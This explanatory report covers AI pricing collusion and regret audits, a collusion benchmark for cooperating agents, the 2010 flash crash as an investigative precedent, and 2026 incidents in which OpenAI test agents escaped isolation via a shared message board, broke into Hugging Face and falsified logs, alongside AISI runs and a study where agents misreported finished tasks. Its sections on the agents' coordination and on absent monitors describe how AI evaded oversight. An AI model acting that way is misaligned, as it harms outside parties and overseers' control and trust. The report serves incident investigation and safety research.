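In Anthropic's pricing game, when the sellers had a private channel, one argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the sellers matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

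Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices alone do not establish it. Sellers in a competitive Bertrand game also end up at the same price, and copies of one model may independently choose the same number. Anthropic did not report how far the prices were above the wholesale price of 10. A further test would be to list one seller's product at a high price and see whether the others undercut it. Competing sellers should, while sellers keeping prices high together should not.

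Prices can even stay high because of a common cause. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe earlier work on pairs of identical algorithms that make no random choices. Both try the same prices at the same moments, so neither gets any data on what it would earn by undercutting the other. This may be why Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found high prices when two copies of the UCB algorithm competed. On a scale from cost (0) to the highest allowed price (1), their price stayed at about 0.93. Of the 21 pairings that did not include UCB, 20 reached the competitive range within ten million rounds.

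The same researchers found that the prices language models set depend on how a company deploys them. Agents that saw the full recent price history and set a new price every round kept prices high, even though the products were identical. Other agents saw only a summary and chose a probability for each possible price every 25 rounds. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. The deployments differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Still, Bichler and colleagues reasonably conclude that auditing a pricing agent's model and prompt is not enough.

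### Auditing a seller by its regret

Hartline and colleagues propose judging a seller by its results, without inspecting its model, prompt or rivals. Their audit measures regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned with different prices if everyone else had behaved the same way.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 2 dollars can charge 4, 6 or 8, and its rival always charges 8. Half of all days are quiet, and on those days the ten customers will pay at most 4. On the other days, which are busy, they will pay up to 8. The seller can tell which days will be busy. It charges 4 on quiet days and 8 on busy ones, when it shares the customers with its rival.

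| Prices | Profit on a quiet day | Profit on a busy day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on quiet days, 8 on busy days (actual) | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Always 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always 6 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Always 8 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 on quiet days, 6 on busy days | 20 | 40 | 30 |

External regret compares the seller's average profit with what the best single price would have earned. No single price would have earned more than 20, so a seller that earned 25 has no external regret. But on busy days it could have earned more by undercutting its rival. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, detects this because it allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. Replacing every 8 with a 6 would have raised the average profit from 25 to 30, so the seller's calibrated regret is 5. The auditor does not need to know which days were busy, because the seller's prices distinguish them.

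The audit estimates this number in five steps:

1. Record how likely the seller was to choose each price in every round, the price it charged and how much it sold.
2. Estimate what it would have sold at other prices, by dividing the sales at each price by the probability of charging it. If the seller charges 6 on one busy day in 20 and sells 10 kettles, those sales count as 200 on that day and zero on the other 19. The average is 10, which is what it would have sold by charging 6 every time.
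3. Find the most profitable replacement for each price, and add up the gains.
4. Repeat the calculation for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keep the lowest regret.
5. Add a margin for error, and pass the seller if the total is within the limit.

Step 4 resolves uncertainty about costs in the seller's favour, which creates a loophole. In the example, calibrated regret is 5 if the cost is 2, 2.5 if it is 3, and zero if it is 4. At a cost of 4, five sales at 8 dollars earn as much as ten at 6. A regulator who thinks the cost could be 4 would therefore have to pass the seller. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports the same problem in simulations. Q-learning sellers with high prices had high regret when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but low regret when the auditor's range of possible costs was much too wide.

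The audit also needs a lot of data. With three prices, each charged at least 5% of the time, the original formula requires about 4.7 million rounds to reduce the margin for error to a tenth of the highest possible revenue per round. This may be feasible for an online marketplace, but not for a seller that changes its prices once a day. Sellers that never try some prices could not pass the original audit but can pass the refined version, which uses worst-case assumptions about what those prices would have earned.

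Another limitation is that the result applies to one run. Hartline, Wang and Zhang imagine a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes. They defend this by arguing that nobody can identify a collusive algorithm from observable data alone. An auditor with access to the agent can at least run it many times.

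### High prices without threats

Economists have usually held that collusion requires some way to reward cooperation and punish price cuts. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can stay high without one. Suppose one customer arrives each round, costs are zero, and two sellers can charge any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10. Seller R picks a price at random each round, without reacting to anything. Seller L uses a learning algorithm whose regret shrinks towards zero.

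L soon learns to charge 5 dollars. At that price it makes the sale whenever R charges 6 or more, and half the time when R also charges 5, so it earns 5 × 0.55 = 2.75 a round on average. Charging 4 would earn 2.60 and charging 6 would earn 2.70. R earns 1.25 a round on average. Customers pay 4 dollars on average, although the competitive price is 1 or 2. R never responds to what L does, so it cannot threaten L, and L is only choosing its most profitable price.

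R can do better by choosing some prices more often than others. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculate that the best fixed pattern leads to an average price of about 74% of what a monopolist would charge. If L's algorithm has low calibrated regret, neither seller can then gain much by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats.

In a regret audit, L would pass and R would fail. While L charges 5, R could earn 4 dollars a round by always charging 4, so its regret is 2.75. R would not earn that much for long, because L would learn to undercut it. But the regret calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so the audit catches a seller that keeps its own prices high to influence its rival's.

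When one seller passes, an auditor can certify only that the seller responded well to the market it faced. L passes even though its customers pay far more than the competitive price. If every seller in a Bertrand market has almost no calibrated regret, prices must be close to competitive, as long as the auditor has the right costs. Low external regret does not guarantee this, because both sellers can have it under some patterns of high prices.

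Failing the audit does not prove coordination either. R might be deliberately steering L, or its owner might just have installed a bad pricing program. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) objects to calling this case collusion, since only R behaves uncompetitively and collusion takes at least two. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think the definition may need to be widened. Whether the case counts as collusion matters in court, but customers pay the same price either way. Hartline still concludes that regulators have to act against both manipulative and careless sellers to get competitive prices.

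Regret audits may also miss the correlated bids that Xu and colleagues studied. Honest bidders have some regret because they vary their bids in ways that an auditor cannot explain. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, correlated bidders had no more regret than honest ones, and any limit that passed the honest bidders also passed the correlated ones. An auditor therefore has to compare the sellers' records with one another as well as audit each separately.

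### Groups that are supposed to cooperate

Agents that work for one company may favour one another at the expense of the whole group, and there is no competitive price to serve as a benchmark for detecting this. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how the same group behaves when collusion is easier and when it is harder. The agents divide up software tasks, schedule meetings or manage hospital patients and resources. They all talk on one public channel in the benchmark runs, and two of them also have a private channel in the test runs.

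Each outcome has a known score, so the researchers can calculate how far the group falls short of the best result. They also calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average possible gain minus that of the two suspects. For example, if each suspect could have gained 1 point and each of the others 4, the advantage is 3. This measure can reveal favouritism that leaves the group's total unchanged. Finally, a language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

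| Change from the benchmark | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise the pair's joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a private channel, even without instructions to do so. Their finding that 11 of the 19 models showed a rise is weak support for this. If the channel made no difference, about half of the models would show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The result for agents instructed to favour each other is much harder to explain by chance.

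Across the models, the measures of talk and action had a weak negative correlation. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then made ordinary choices, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. An auditor who reads only the messages will therefore raise some false alarms and miss some real favouritism.

The private channel also let the pair communicate more, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra discussion. A second channel that everyone can read would be a useful control. Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the auditor already knows which agents to suspect. A group of 45 agents has 990 possible pairs, so testing every pair with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 50 of them even if none were colluding.

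## Investigating a system already in use

Investigators of a system in use have to work with whatever records exist, usually of events that happened only once, whereas laboratory researchers can choose what to record before a run and repeat the run afterwards. The fullest precedent for such an investigation comes from the stock market, where trading programs affected one another long before AI agents existed.

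### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell to almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close. Most of the fall happened in a few minutes, and prices recovered much of the loss almost as quickly.

US regulators published their account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. It centred on one investment firm, which used a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. The reselling increased the volume, so the selling program sped up. For example,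 if these traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times in a minute, they add 10,000 to the volume, and the program then tries to sell about 900 more contracts, although no long-term investor has bought any.

In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The exchange then automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The firm's program finished selling in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the firm had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts by other methods.

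CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected the next day. It pointed out that the firm's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in the E-mini and less than 9% of the trading while the program ran. These percentages are a poor measure of the program's effect because much of the other trading was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. CME's other objection is stronger. The program sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising, so its selling alone cannot explain why the price fell.

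Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) then reconstructed the crash in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, using records that showed which account made each trade. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. A tester who compared how these programs behaved during the crash and on an ordinary day might therefore have found nothing wrong. The programs could still have done harm, because a trading pattern that does no damage when there are plenty of buyers can make a fall worse when there are few.

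Others looked for causes outside those few minutes or outside that market. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) devised a measure of how one-sided trading had become and argued that it had given warning of the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) recalculated the measure and found that it peaked after the crash. Traders normally keep prices in line between markets by buying in one and selling in another, and Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) blamed the breakdown of this activity during the crash.

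In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made it look as though more people wanted to sell. This is a crime called spoofing. The US authorities said that his orders contributed to the crash and had at times made up over 20% of the sell orders in the E-mini. But he switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and neither charge required prosecutors to prove that he caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it, and that the data fitted the regulators' original account.

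### Why complete records did not settle the cause

The investigators agreed on almost everything in the records but disagreed about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which no record contains. Philosophers' tests of causation all depend on comparing actual events with such alternatives, and nobody can rerun that afternoon with a slower selling program to see what would have changed.

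Even with a rerun, investigators would have had to agree on the baseline. If the baseline is that the firm sold nothing, the sale may look like the cause. If it is the same sale spread over five hours, the cause is the program's design. If it is the same program on a calmer day, the cause is the state of the market. All three answers could be correct, because each depends on a different baseline.

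Traders' intentions are also hard to infer from trading data. An order that a trader means to cancel looks much like one cancelled after a change of mind. Sarao's orders were in the exchange's records from the start, but the 2010 report did not mention him.

By June 2010, before there was a settled explanation, regulators had approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares after a sudden price change. This remedy makes sense whichever program started the fall.

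### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some agents found a way to leave messages in an internal service that all the agents used to install software. These agents later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

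On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such organisation. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

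OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of July's security response did not realise the significance of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
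| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded the shared service | Staff rebuilt it, which also cleared the message board |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumed, and agents set up a new board | No reasoning monitor was running on these tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which then shut them out | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the break-in |

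Before the attack, the staff who answered the 27 June alert had linked the activity to an improvised message board. This was the most important fact, but the people who decided to resume testing did not know it.

Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled its monitoring systems. OpenAI says it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure everything the models could do. It says its other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but it had not extended them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

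### No single culprit among 700 agents

The traces show much of what each agent did. One agent started the main board to ask for help with a task it could not solve. Another agent with the same task sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, but it was not a main coordinator of the attack. A third found working login details for Hugging Face accounts, and a fourth gained deeper access and began to direct the others.

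Removing the agent that started the board would probably not have prevented contact, because agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier. It is harder to say how much the attack depended on its coordinators. The 11 that METR identified as most important had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But many other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not discover, so the fall does not show that the remaining agents needed coordinators.

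The tasks explain more. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication, which would have affected every agent running on the research model.

The attack continued because of a shared mistake. Many agents had already worked out the secret answers they needed to submit, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the scoring system to check how they got the answers. They searched Hugging Face largely for information about this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. An investigator who looked only for the agent that broke in would miss that the mistake came from a difference between the published test and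 the one OpenAI ran.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology, though the company accepts that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the incident. Its decisions about which tasks to set, which safeguards to use and when to resume testing affected all the agents, whereas other agents could probably have replaced most of them.

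### Whether the group made its members behave worse

Anderson argues that the group made its members behave worse, and some of the traces support this. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

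But agents rarely found the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. As Anderson acknowledges, they may have been unusually willing to follow bad examples, and the group may only have helped them justify what they were already doing. METR used AI agents to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring system, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. These classifications rest on the agents' own statements, and METR did not check them closely.

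The group also restrained some of its members. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents read the board and refused to take part. However, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

METR's main analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it has no baseline of agents that had equally hard tasks and equally large budgets but never found it. An investigator could compare each agent's conduct before and after it first read the board. But an agent might have become more reckless even without reading it, since OpenAI found that agents tended to turn to riskier methods the longer they worked.

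There is better evidence that the group made its members more capable. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot use information from the scoring that follows. Some agents arranged for this information to reach the board after they had stopped, so other agents could use it. METR judges that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the group's results alone.

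### Contact between separate test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cybersecurity test. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), covers 25 to 28 July and reports that nobody came to harm, as far as AISI knows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

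AISI had given the agents open internet access on purpose and disabled some safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons says nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI saw signs of possible deception and had not expected behaviour this serious.

Anderson reports that copies of Mythos 5 in different runs used public code repositories to coordinate, and used accounts that other agents had created. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but if an agent in one run left something that changed the behaviour of agents in later runs, the runs were not independent and 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often one agent would misbehave alone. Resetting the test environment between runs is not enough to isolate them, because messages on the public internet survive the reset.

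A monitor that watches each agent separately can miss a harmful task whose steps are spread across several agents.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied a much smaller group under conditions closer to everyday use. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and put them on two chat servers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them misbehave.

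The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed private information and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher twice approved a drastic alternative, the agent reset its email program and lost access to its own mail. It did not properly check that the secret was gone. The agent carried out the reset, but the researcher had pressed for it, the people who set up the agent had not given it a suitable tool, and the software let someone other than the owner approve the action. An investigator with only the agent's own report would have learned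 that it completed a reset, but little about why it did so or whether it worked.

This case also shows why traces need to include people. Humans prompted most of the agents' actions, and a name in a chat does not prove who sent a message or what they had authority to request. Agents could also edit their own instructions, so the instructions an investigator read at the end of the study might not be the ones that applied when a failure occurred.

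Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often. They note that their set-up let several users share an agent, against the software's security advice. They also published links to the raw logs so that others can check their interpretations.

### The order of an investigation

The investigator's first task is to stop the harm without destroying the evidence. When OpenAI took the overloaded service offline in early July, it preserved the old storage before rebuilding. It copied the later message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the surrounding systems that they might have been able to alter the board. METR thinks this is unlikely but could not rule it out.

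The next step is to map every place where agents could have affected one another. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the internal service. Agents also exchanged files on outside websites, including Hugging Face. An investigator can find such places by searching the traces for anything one agent wrote and another later read.

The next step is to work out which agent did what. METR began with traces that OpenAI had selected for signs of the break-in, eventually about 285 of them. To check whether these were enough, it took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that wrote them. It found only three. OpenAI confirmed with a larger sample that most of the attackers were missing. It then supplied every trace that mentioned the board, bringing the total to about 1,300, and METR repeated the check on 100 random messages.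 This time METR found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Other investigators could use the same check, since selecting only suspicious-looking traces may leave out most of the agents involved.

Names alone are not enough to identify agents. METR initially mistook one agent's name for that of a project phase, and at least one agent accidentally posted under another's name. The traces also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time.

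Investigators also have to check whether the records are accurate. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their actions in about 7% of the traces, although every case it found was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI states that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and scoring systems read. The two organisations may be describing different logs, but neither report explains the difference. Comparing the traces with records that the agents could not reach, such as those kept by Hugging Face, would help investigators find falsified entries.

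Many of the traces were millions of tokens long, so METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misrepresented some of the evidence. Anderson recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from a different family. This seems sensible for investigations too.

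Once the sequence of events is clear, the investigator can replay the important moments with one thing changed. For example, to learn whether contact made the agents behave worse, one could restart them just before they first read the board, with and without its messages. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, which was a reasonable precaution but prevented METR from running this experiment, the most informative one. OpenAI ran a related test and found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they had the instructions and software used in its products. This is good evidence that the set-up mattered, but it does not measure the effect of contact.

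Outside investigators should join early, while there is still time to ask for missing records. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and its understanding changed substantially each time it received more data. It accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. It also set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of the safeguards and the company's response. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that, while editing, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not have this problem.

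### What authorities have asked for

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the victim, had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

AEI, an American think tank, argued that the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required anyone to report the incident. If so, the public learned about it mainly because the two companies chose to publish the information.

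The European Commission has more power to demand answers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market and fine their developers. By mid-October, it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission might be able to investigate a model on sale but not the unreleased one that led the attack on Hugging Face.
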